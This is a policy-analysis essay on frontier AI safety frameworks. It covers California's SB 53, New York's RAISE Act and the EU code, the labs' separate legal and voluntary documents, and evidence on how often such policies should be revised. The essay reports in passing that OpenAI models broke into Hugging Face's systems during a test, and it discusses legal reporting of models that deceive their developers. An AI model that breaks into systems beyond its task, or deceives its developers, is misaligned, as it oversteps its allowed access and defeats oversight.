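SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, describes two tiers of duties. The lower tier applies to any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. The stricter tier applies to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

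According to the legal text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company in the stricter tier must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model weights and internal use of its own models. But the law sets no threshold and prescribes no safeguard, so a company with a very lenient threshold complies as long as it publishes the threshold and keeps to it.

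The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must also describe in the framework what would trigger an update.

These rules require companies to explain changes to the public, but the explanation may come late. The law does not require notice or approval before a change, and it does not forbid a company to weaken its framework. If a company raised its threshold for laboratory tasks from "twice as often" to "five times as often" and released a model the next day, it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments with the release, but it could wait another four weeks to publish the new threshold and its reasons.

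The law also does not define "material" or set a standard for a justification. In April 2026 Google narrowed its rule for reassessing improved models and wrote in its change log only that it had "included more detail". A court would have to decide whether a note like that is a sufficient justification.

A company that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or makes a misleading statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Gallagher argues that this penalty does little to deter companies, and reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. But the law does not specify how to count violations, so a long breach might cost much more than a single penalty.

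The attorney general also has to find out about violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general to discover breaches. The law's whistleblower protections are fairly strong. They cover staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report problems. A company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, but these summaries are exempt from public records requests.

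### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act closely follows California's law, including its requirements for a yearly review and published reasons for changes. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California generally allows.

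The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Companies may sign and follow the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* stresses that the code itself is not binding. According to METR (2026), signatories have had to comply since August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin a year later. The Act's safety requirements generally start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that it complies.

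| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Review of the framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think the framework inadequate |
| Notice of a change | Publication within 30 days | Publication within 30 days | To the European AI Office within five business days |
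| Reasons for a change | Published | Published | In a change log for the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million. A signatory gives the European Union's AI Office its full framework but can choose to publish only a summary.

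All three regimes grew out of the companies' own practice. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such rules by the think tank CSIS, calls the process a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". The coercive pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described therefore came after imitation had already spread the frameworks' basic form.

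### Anthropic's second document

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The company said it would be its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The compliance framework is therefore the one California can enforce.

The two documents differed most in what had to happen when a model reached a threshold. The Responsible Scaling Policy still contained the promise to pause. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic dropped the promise two months later. Because the promise was in the voluntary document, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify the change, but the company published a long justification.

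Anthropic wrote that the compliance framework covers cyberattacks as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy later dropped several of these subjects, which left the compliance framework broader on them, though it is weaker in some other respects.

### OpenAI's second document

OpenAI published its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and said the new document focused on specific regulatory obligations. In the document itself, OpenAI identifies it as the company's framework under California's law. It is also the public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the European code.

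For cyberattacks, the highest tier in OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework matches the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework almost word for word, but the consequences differ. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level. The Frontier Governance Framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, a term it does not define. It allows OpenAI to approve further development when the remaining risk is acceptable, but it contains no explicit promise to halt.

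In February 2026 the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken California law by departing from the Preparedness Framework. By the time Astra reached the Critical level in September, OpenAI had named a different document as its legal framework, so anyone who thought its halt inadequate would have had a weaker legal case. They would still have had some case, because OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases.

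Because of the European code, the new document also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had previously tracked as persuasion and then dropped. But OpenAI defines no tiers for it, calls its approach exploratory, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The law has not yet led OpenAI to adopt a rule on manipulation that could delay a model.

OpenAI's rules for changing its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, are stricter than its rules for changing the voluntary Preparedness Framework. It promises to assess the Frontier Governance Framework at least every 12 months, to present material updates to two boards or board committees, and to publish the changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. Its legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. OpenAI does not have to publish the result of its yearly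 review of the Preparedness Framework.

### The argument over separate documents

Gallagher argues that a company can put its detailed promises in a policy with no legal force, put vague ones in the text that binds it, and then weaken the detailed ones whenever it likes. An audit would not help much, because a company will probably pass an audit against a document it designed to be easy to comply with.

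Anthropic's statements strengthen the charge. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said the law would make companies publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks, and cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. When it announced the compliance framework, it said that commitments to transparency "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". That remark referred to publishing frameworks and test results, which Anthropic has continued to do. But a reader of the endorsement could reasonably have expected the law to cover the Responsible Scaling Policy.

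The companies argue that a voluntary policy should be free to differ from the law. Anthropic wants its policy to describe what it thinks best practice should be, including where that goes beyond legal requirements. OpenAI points out that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on the amount of computing power used in training. SB 53, for example, covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's for severe harm.

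There is also a practical reason to keep the documents apart. If a company can be penalized for breaking any promise it publishes, its lawyers will want it to make fewer promises and word them loosely. xAI may be an example. It used a single document for both purposes and dropped its numerical rules six months after SB 53 took effect, though it may have had other reasons.

SB 53 also partly covers voluntary policies. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they appear in the compliance document. A company that claimed in its voluntary policy to run a safety test, knowing that it did not, could face a penalty. This rule would not prevent the company from ending the test and deleting the claim.

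Separate documents therefore make sense for experimental targets, which a company should be able to test and drop, but less sense for promises it uses to win the trust of employees, customers and legislators. Anthropic or OpenAI could copy a few such promises into its legal framework and leave the rest in the voluntary one.

### When companies kept their promises under the Clean Air Act

A study of American factories gives some idea of when regulation makes voluntary promises more reliable. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined under what conditions a commitment to self-policing led to better compliance at industrial plants subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these plants had committed to policing their own compliance under an Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduced penalties for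 companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations.

Plants were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a history of poor compliance were less likely to keep theirs. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a company's own wish to obey the rules but cannot replace conventional enforcement.

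Surveillance helped and explicit threats did not, possibly because a company that makes a promise under threat mainly wants the threat to go away, and the promise alone may achieve that. Regular inspections continue after the promise and give the company a reason to do the work. But regulators do not choose their targets at random, so the plants they threatened may have been less committed from the start.

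The finding about surveillance applies best to AI, and it is discouraging for SB 53. Clean Air Act inspectors could visit a plant and compare its emissions with limits set by the government. California has no comparable inspectors for AI models and no limits of its own, so it relies largely on what companies report about rules they wrote themselves. The finding about competitors is also relevant to Anthropic's argument that one company cannot safely hold back alone. If a company is more likely to keep its promises when its rivals are also under scrutiny, inspecting the whole industry should make each company's framework more reliable.

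The finding about threats is harder to apply, because a law that covers every large developer is quite different from a regulator threatening a particular plant. Short and Toffel also studied whether companies obeyed fixed legal rules, whereas an AI company can rewrite its framework and then comply with the new version. So the finding may not mean that Anthropic and OpenAI take their voluntary frameworks, which they wrote before any law threatened them with penalties, more seriously than their compliance documents, which they wrote because of such a law.

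### The first year of SB 53

California's attorney general had apparently announced no penalties under SB 53 by early December 2026, but this does not show that companies are complying. The state's yearly reports on safety incidents and whistleblower complaints are due starting 1 January 2027. They will be anonymous and aggregated, so they will not identify the companies involved.

The most detailed study of the law's implementation is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November 2026. Scott Singer led the writing, with twelve co-writers including Ziosi. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as an answer to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law lets companies design their own safeguards, requires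 them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies some power to verify it.

The report is mainly a guide for the officials who must implement SB 53, and does not assess whether companies have complied. Ziosi and colleagues think California's early decisions will shape its policy for years. These include which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort through incident reports. The required level of detail matters most for revisions, because a company with a vague framework can change its practices considerably without having to amend the document. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and want California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it learns of serious incidents.

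The second concern is about a real gap in SB 53. A company must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. It must report other harm only if the harm results from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The company must also report a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 53 may therefore not have required OpenAI to report that its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

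People who shape these rules also move between companies and governments. One of the Carnegie writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. A member of the study's advisory group now works at OpenAI.

### Proposals for independent monitors

California has begun to create a profession of AI auditors, but does not yet require anyone to use them. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes two recent laws. Senate Bill 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to verify AI systems, and a company that uses one can cite the audit in court if someone sues it over harm. The criteria for approving these organisations are due in May 2027. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029.

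On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to consider compulsory verification and auditors stationed inside companies. The resulting report appeared two months later. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it proposes that the state set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build its successors.

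Minimum standards, unlike SB 53, would prevent a company from revising its framework to go below a minimum set by the state, whatever reasons it published. The company could still make other revisions. Monitors with regular access could also check whether a company's practices had changed while its framework stayed the same. Both measures are needed, because a monitor who can only compare a company with its own framework has little to report if the framework is vague.

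Opponents of detailed rules reply that legislators cannot keep up with the technology. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for this reason that compulsory transparency is the right starting point. Gallagher suggests borrowing from financial accounting, where an expert private body writes the standards and a government regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised on California's report, has proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private bodies work out how to meet them.

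The companies are now among those pressing for monitors. In his November legislative proposals, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and for evaluators inside the laboratories.

None of the recommendations was law in early December 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to put them into effect. California bills normally take effect the following January, and faster action usually requires a two-thirds vote. Congress could also override the state, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In March 2026 the White House recommended pre-empting state AI laws but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

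## What frequent revision costs: evidence from city schools, newspapers and AI companies

The laws of 2025 and 2026 require companies to explain their revisions but do not limit how often they revise. That matters if frequent revision does harm even when each change is good. The worry is churn, which means changing a policy before anyone can observe its effects. The clearest case comes from American city schools.

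### Thirteen reforms in three years

The political scientist Frederick Hess argued in *Spinning Wheels* (1998) that constant reform, which he called "policy churn", caused much of the trouble in American city schools. Many people in the 1990s thought these schools needed more aggressive reform.

Hess's *Replication data for: Spinning Wheels*, the summary filed with the study's data, describes 325 interviews in 57 urban school districts over nine months in 1995. Hess interviewed people in the same set of positions in each district and asked what had happened to five kinds of reform between 1992 and 1995. The interviewees included journalists, local businesspeople, union heads and school board members, according to Billy Tashman's review of the book in City Limits, a New York magazine. In Education Next's *Beware of Superintendents Who Push for Too Much Reform*, Hess reports an average of 13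 major reforms per district in three years, or more than four a year.

Superintendents, who run the districts, usually stayed for three years or less and could do little to raise pupils' results in that time. Their communities and profession therefore judged them by how hard they seemed to be working, and launching a reform was the most visible kind of work. Districts often replaced superintendents who launched no reforms with more energetic ones. In *A political explanation of policy selection* (1999), Hess argued that these incentives, rather than educational merit, also influenced which reforms leaders chose. They favoured popular measures that disrupted little and so changed little. Insiders then judged the results generously, so the failure of one reform did not slow the launch of the next.

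Old programmes seldom ended, because closing one meant a fight, so teachers worked under many at once. New teachers might embrace the latest reform, but experienced ones had learned to tell themselves "this too shall pass", close their doors and wait. In Hull, Massachusetts, a new superintendent delighted the newspapers but overwhelmed teachers by launching so many plans in 18 months. The superintendent then left for a larger district before many of the plans were finished.

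A separate study in the American Southeast reached a similar result. The researchers had expected to blame state officials for overregulating schools, but found instead that too many reforms had started and stopped since 1983 (Olson, 1995, *Rapid Turnover in Leadership Impedes Reforms, Study Finds*). John Dornan, who directed the organisation behind the study, said that reforms treated as cure-alls one year were discarded the next.

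Hess's evidence is stronger on the number of reforms than on the harm they did. He spoke to fewer than six people per district on average, who relied partly on memory. A district with failing schools also has more reason to try new reforms, so poor results may have caused some of the churn. Tashman called the book "maddeningly vague" and objected that the remedies Hess favoured, such as vouchers, had not improved teaching either.

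A superintendent's incentives apply only partly to AI companies. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk led their companies when the first frameworks were published and still do, so none is a newcomer trying to make a mark. But a safety team, like a superintendent, has trouble proving that its work made a difference, and it can point to a new version of the framework.

### Finnish newspapers and Stanford's rulebook

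Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett (1993) studied 1,011 Finnish newspaper organisations over 193 years. They estimated that when a newspaper changed something about itself, its risk of failure rose immediately and then declined with time. The likelihood that it would make another change of the same type followed the same pattern.

If both findings are right, frequent change is worse than the same changes spread out. If the extra risk takes two years to fade, a newspaper that changes every five years faces it for two years out of five, while one that changes every two years always faces it. Each change also makes the next one more likely to come early.

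Other studies had found that change improved an organisation's chances of survival. In *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change*, Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002) doubted both these findings and the opposite ones, because the usual methods can mislead in either direction. For example, if it is mainly struggling firms that replace their leaders, replacing a leader will seem to cause failure.

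The finding that each change makes further change more likely could come from a sorting effect. Suppose four firms have fixed habits and will make zero, one, two and three changes over ten years. All four start in the group that has not changed yet, but only the two that change most often ever join the group that has changed twice. That group will have the highest rate of further change, although no firm has altered its habits. Beck and colleagues therefore compared each firm or rule with itself over time, using four sets of data, and their results differed dramatically from those of the standard method. They thought it more plausible that a change would fix a problem and make the next change less necessary.

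In *The Dynamics of Rules*, March, Schulz and Zhou (2000) coded Stanford University's rules on subjects from student honour to purchasing. The records ran from 1891 to 1987, according to a Finnish review of the book, Vakkuri's *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto* (2002). The more often Stanford had changed a rule, the more likely it was to change that rule again. Rules that depended on one another tended to change at about the same time. Stanford created more rules than it dropped, but the number of rules did not grow exponentially.

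Anthropic's policy shows similar patterns, most clearly in the repeated rewording of its threshold for automated AI research. The competitor clauses depend on that threshold, so each rewording since version 3.0 has also changed when they would apply. Beck and colleagues' objection applies here too, because Anthropic may revise more readily than other companies, and this threshold may be the hardest to write. Comparing Anthropic's own revision rate over time helps a little, because a constant tendency to revise cannot explain why revisions became much more frequent after version 3.0. Faster progress in AI might explain the increase, and so might the ordinary faults of a newly written document.

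### Costs to AI companies and their readers

Nobody has studied AI frameworks the way Hess studied school reforms, so the evidence for each drawback of frequent revision has to come from the published texts and from what people involved have said.

Revisions make results hard to compare. xAI modified its honesty test between one model and the next, and Google redefined its weapons threshold between two models. Anthropic's version 3.0 removed more points of comparison at once. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz noted that the company had removed its checkpoints for effective compute. It had also stopped checking its models for autonomy, which it now assumes they have. The old lower threshold for weapons roughly matches the new category for known chemical and biological weapons, but the old category for cyberattacks has no new counterpart.

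A company can avoid much of this problem by publishing results under both the old rule and the new one. In the invented trial with volunteers, suppose that people using last year's model completed the tasks 1.7 times as often as people using a search engine. The company then drops the search engine comparison and reports that this year's model is 1.3 times as helpful as last year's. Multiplying the two figures gives 2.2, which is above the old threshold of two, but a reader who had only the second figure would think there was little to worry about. The calculation works only if the tasks and the kind of volunteer stay the same.

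There is much less evidence that revisions waste staff's work. No company appears to have described staff finishing a safeguard for a standard that it then dropped. The nearest case is Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its systems, which the looser security standard of version 2.2 may not have required. Karnofsky still considered the limit a good bet, but he worried that concentrating on the theft of model weights had drawn effort away from many smaller security improvements. In his account, the problem was more that the standard was unclear than that it changed. The account also comes from one person, who led the later rewrite and thought the old policy distorted the company's priorities.

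Karnofsky thought old targets should be replaced instead of added to, because giving staff two incompatible plans would be "a recipe for dysfunction". Something similar happened to teachers when districts left their old programmes running. Anthropic removed the old plan, though it now maintains a policy, a compliance framework, a roadmap and a series of Risk Reports.

The burden on readers is easier to estimate. Anthropic's first Risk Report was 104 pages long. At that length, a report every three to six months comes to between 208 and 416 pages a year from one company. Much of this is new information that outsiders asked for, so it is worth the added reading. Revision also causes rereading, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all left important changes out of their announcements or change logs, and a careful reader has to compare the full texts each time.

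Frequent revision may lead some readers to stop studying the policies closely. Mowshowitz wrote that the exact wording of a new policy would normally deserve closer attention, but that Anthropic could change it at any time, so everything depended on trust. Mowshowitz is only one reader, and still wrote two long posts about the policy, but this attitude resembles that of the teachers who closed their doors.

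The evidence for lost trust is also testimony. Besides objecting that people had relied on the old promises, Mowshowitz put the word "commitment" in quotation marks throughout the discussion of version 3.0. Mowshowitz wrote that the quotation marks would go if Anthropic clearly identified promises that it could change only through a slower, well-defined procedure. No survey seems to have measured whether employees, customers or legislators trust the companies less than before.

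These complaints are better evidence about the effects of broken promises than about the effects of frequent revision. Anthropic had not revised its policy for more than nine months before version 3.0. A company could lose its reputation by breaking a promise in a single edit, even if it had changed nothing for five years, whereas it could revise its testing methods every month without breaking any promises.

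### A twelve-month safeguard and a six-month rule

A company can revise a requirement too often to learn whether it works. Suppose a safeguard takes twelve months to build and the company rewrites the requirement every six months. If each rewrite makes all the earlier work useless, the company never finishes a safeguard that it could test.

Some of the work usually carries over. Suppose half of it does. When the first rewrite arrives, the team has done six months' work, and three months' worth is still useful. Just before the second rewrite it has the equivalent of nine months' work, before the third 10.5 and before the fourth 11.25. The total approaches twelve months but never reaches it. If two-thirds carries over, the team finishes after a little more than 17 months, about three weeks before the next rewrite.

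Three weeks is too short to learn much about whether the new safeguard works. Suppose outsiders used to find a serious hole in the company's defences every two months on average. Even if the safeguard did nothing, there would be a 72% chance that they found none in three weeks, but only a 5% chance over six months and about 0.25% over a year. A clean record over a year would therefore be strong evidence that the safeguard works.

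The company could learn other things sooner by attacking the safeguard in its own laboratory, measuring how much computing power the safeguard uses, and counting how often it blocks harmless requests. But the company could not learn that early whether determined attackers would find a way around the safeguard once they had time to study it.

The cost of a revision also depends on what the company rewrites. Changing who signs a report, for example, does not interrupt work on a safeguard. Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections in operation since May 2025, through five revisions of its policy, so it has had time to learn how well they resist jailbreaks. Its definition of automated AI research lasted only 37 days in version 3.0 and 97 in version 3.1, but nobody had to build a new safeguard for either definition.

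People may be unable to learn from a framework even when its text is stable. xAI kept its limit on dishonesty for ten months but changed the test in that time. A reader who compared only the versions of the framework would not have seen the change.

### What it costs to keep a rule too long

Rules can also be revised too rarely. *Impermanent institutionalization* (Schulz, 2003) starts from a surprising finding in research on written rules that, in some settings, the longer a rule had gone unchanged, the less likely the organisation was to make a small revision and the more likely it was to suspend the rule altogether. Schulz used a simulation to explore a possible explanation, which is that an organisation may tolerate a rule that fits its circumstances less and less well until the rule is too outdated to repair.

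Anthropic's pause commitment may be an example. The company amended the rest of the policy three times before removing the commitment entirely. Smaller and earlier revisions, such as a limit on how long a pause would last, might have preserved part of the promise, and might also have started the same argument sooner.

The best-documented problem with rigid frameworks is that their tests become outdated. Anthropic found that its models had become too capable for its biological risk tests. A framework that named those tests would have required the company to keep running them after they could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a merely knowledgeable one. Similarly, if OpenAI had kept the beta framework's ratings of models with safeguards in place for the sake of stability, weak safeguards could have continued to look strong.

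A fixed rule can also reward a company for denying what its models can do, as Karnofsky said of the old Anthropic policy, and it can commit a company too early to a poor approach. Karnofsky promoted strong protection of model weights in 2023. He still thought it extremely important in 2026, but he had come to doubt that it should take priority over broader protection against many kinds of attack. He may be wrong, but a company bound to its 2023 priorities would have had little chance to find out, and if its rivals had copied those priorities, they would not have tried the alternative either.

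Except for the outdated tests, the evidence for these drawbacks is also testimony, mostly from people who wanted the rules changed. Neither side has anything as solid as a count of accidents at chemical plants.

Karnofsky also described a practice that slows revision. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report explaining why it believed it met its ASL-3 standard. When someone later proposed changing the safeguards or exempting a customer from them, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Staff could still make the change if they had a reason they were willing to write down.

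### What punishing broken promises teaches

It is easier to show that a company has broken a precise promise than a vague one. xAI stated its honesty rule as a number, so anyone could see that the company had broken it. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show that Amazon had broken its promise of "appropriate safeguards". A public list of broken promises would therefore make Amazon look better than xAI, and a company writing its first framework would learn to imitate Amazon. Yet a company that makes ten precise promises and breaks one may well be safer than a company that makes none.

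Karnofsky's regret about the ambition of Anthropic's first policy is slight evidence that criticism and penalties have this effect, and xAI's removal of its numerical rules may be as well.

If nobody minds when a company breaks a promise, a careless company can freely make the same promises as a careful one, and promises no longer help outsiders tell the two apart. Karnofsky wanted critics to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening a commitment. That is a reasonable way to judge a change in a testing method. It suits a pause commitment less well, because much of the value of such a promise is that the company will find it hard to withdraw when circumstances change. A critic who considers only whether withdrawing makes sense today ignores the people who relied on the promise.

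A better scorecard would count the measures a company never promised as well as the promises it broke. It could list companies across the top and important safety measures down the side, and record whether each company never promised the measure, promised it, or carries it out. A company that broke a promise would lose credit for that measure but would not fall below a rival that had never offered it. However, many promises are too vague to score, and companies word them so differently that two entries in the same row might not mean the same thing. The most important entries, which record what a company does, are also the hardest for outsiders to fill in.

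## Why the frameworks were revised, and signs that a commitment will last

The table below compares the main revisions at xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on five questions. It includes OpenAI's February 2026 note about long-range autonomy, which narrowed a requirement without changing the framework's text.

| Revision | Stated reason | Preceding months | Stricter and looser | Evidence published | Cost or saving | Best explanation |
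|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, June 2026 | None apparent for dropping the numerical rules | California's law took effect; European enforcement was due in August | Stricter: covers development. Looser: no numerical limits | None apparent; a corrected honesty test followed in August | Less legal risk; no release was at stake | Legal duty, perhaps with learning |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | A year's experience showed a need for flexibility | A review found four shortfalls | Stricter: AI research threshold. Looser: test schedule, safety margin, escape clause | A description of each shortfall | Saved staff time | Learning |
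| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Theft by insiders mattered little to the dangers covered | Claude Opus 4 was about to need the standard | Looser: excludes more insiders | An argument, but no new finding | Avoided a possible delay to a flagship model | Commercial pressure |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | A pause by one company might make the world less safe | Models neared thresholds that required stronger safeguards | Stricter: Risk Reports, Roadmap. Looser: no pause commitment | Ambiguous biology trials; nothing that tests the claim about pauses | Avoided a possible pause of years | Learning and commercial pressure equally |
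| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | The research threshold could mistake steady progress for acceleration | Models approached the threshold | Stricter: disclosure of redactions. Looser: threshold harder to meet | The case that exposed the flaw | Little, as Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later | Learning |
| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | Better models, faster releases, more developers, more experience | Anthropic and Meta published frameworks; OpenAI reportedly shortened its safety reviews | Stricter: misalignment safeguards. Looser: testing, persuasion | No experiment; footnotes credit Anthropic and Meta | Saved testing time | Commercial pressure for testing; imitation for reports and criteria |
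| OpenAI's note, February 2026 | The text was ambiguous | A coding model passed all three cybersecurity thresholds | Looser: safeguards needed only with long-range autonomy | Substitute tests and expert judgement | Avoided restrictions on internal use | Commercial pressure |
| Google 3.0, September 2025 | Lessons from use, outside experts, best practice | The European code appeared; a model reached the alert threshold for weapons | Stricter: manipulation, internal use. Looser: no wording on putting work on hold | No score for the earlier model under the new weapons definition | May have postponed a safety case | Legal duty for manipulation; learning or commercial pressure for weapons |
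| Google 3.1, April 2026 | Earlier detection of less extreme risks | The Deep Think dispute | Stricter: tracked levels, security. Looser: reassessment of improved models | None | Saves some reassessments | Too little evidence to choose |

Commercial pressure fits best as an explanation where a company narrowed a requirement just as a model was about to trigger it, as Anthropic did in version 2.2 and OpenAI did in its note. Learning from experience fits Anthropic's version 2.0, because the company described what had gone wrong, and version 3.4, because Anthropic soon declared that it had met the threshold it had just made harder to meet. Both explanations fit version 3.0 equally well. Anthropic had found its thresholds hard to apply, and keeping its old promise could soon have stopped its work for years, either of which would have been reason enough for the revision.

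Other people could read the same documents differently. Someone who gave most weight to timing would attribute version 3.4 to commercial pressure, because Anthropic raised the threshold about a week before METR thought Anthropic's models might have reached it. If a forecast about rivals counts as a lesson, learning alone would explain version 3.0. The reason for xAI's deletion is less clear without knowing when the company discovered the fault in its honesty test. If it knew by June, learning explains the deletion about as well as the law does.

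Relying on published evidence also favours companies that write a lot. Of the four companies, only Anthropic has revisions that are best explained by learning, and it also explains its revisions at the greatest length. Google may have learned just as much when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached its alert threshold, but it published no comparison that would show this.

### What the companies copied from each other

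The competitor clause is the provision most likely to have spread from company to company. Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024 to cover rivals with weaker protection. OpenAI added its own clause six months later, along with a rule about risks that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI's footnotes show that it knew Anthropic's policy well at the time. Google extended similar reasoning to its released models in September 2025.

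However, OpenAI's clause has stricter conditions than Google's, and the texts share no unusual phrases. METR's original 2023 proposal had already allowed a developer to continue if others posed unacceptable risks. The companies may have borrowed from that proposal, or each may have worried separately about being the only one to hold back.

Google added harmful manipulation to its framework only five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which is evidence that the companies were not simply copying each other. Their frameworks later converged, but mostly because of the European code.

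Anthropic hoped that other developers would publish roadmaps too, but there is no clear sign that any rival has adopted either the Roadmap or the Risk Report since February 2026. The nearest equivalents are xAI's promise of a yearly risk assessment and Google's reports on individual models. Neither is a regular public account of all the company's models, including internal ones, that explains why the benefits justify the risks.

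Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company, spread much faster. Amodei promised them in September 2026, and Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's. Companies also signed a White House accord that month pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so some of the pressure came from the government.

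Practices also spread through hiring, according to Amodei. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This resembles what DiMaggio and Powell called normative isomorphism, in which professionals carry ideas between employers. But Amodei gives no figures, and he has an interest in telling this story because it supports Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier.

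### Delays and lost revenue

Any company can publish a promise, so the wording of a commitment is weak evidence that it will last. Better evidence comes from actions that would be harder for a careless company than for a careful one. Delaying a profitable product is an obvious candidate.

In November 2026, Anthropic accepted a six-week delay to give its researchers time to strengthen a new model's safeguards, and it limited employees' use of the model in the meantime, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei wrote that the company's misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

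OpenAI has accepted delays too. It held back its largest training run until late August 2026 while it built better security. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Its requests for more data had delayed other models, and Kolter said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, found this encouraging but noted that little is known about when and why the committee acted. It also saw warning signs that the nonprofit meant to oversee OpenAI's business may not be independent enough.

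A company can fake this sign by presenting an ordinary delay as a safety pause. Suppose a new data centre opens six weeks late and the company cannot serve a new model until it opens. The company could announce a six-week safety pause without delaying the launch any further. Outsiders rarely know the original launch date, so they could not tell the difference.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that before approving a launch, boards should estimate what a 90-day delay would cost, including computing bills, obligations to customers and executives' pay. This is meant to make sure that the company can afford to stop. If companies published the estimates, outsiders could also see roughly what a later delay had cost.

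### Rules that became inconvenient

A company's record of following a rule shows whether it would keep the rule only if the rule has conflicted with a release. When the two do conflict, the company can cheat by changing the rule, or its interpretation of the rule, shortly before the release.

One remedy is to judge each model by the rule in force six months before its release. It is doubtful whether Claude Opus 4 passes this test, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the model, and its staff disagreed about what the earlier text required. GPT-5.3-Codex fails on a plain reading of OpenAI's table, although OpenAI interprets the table differently.

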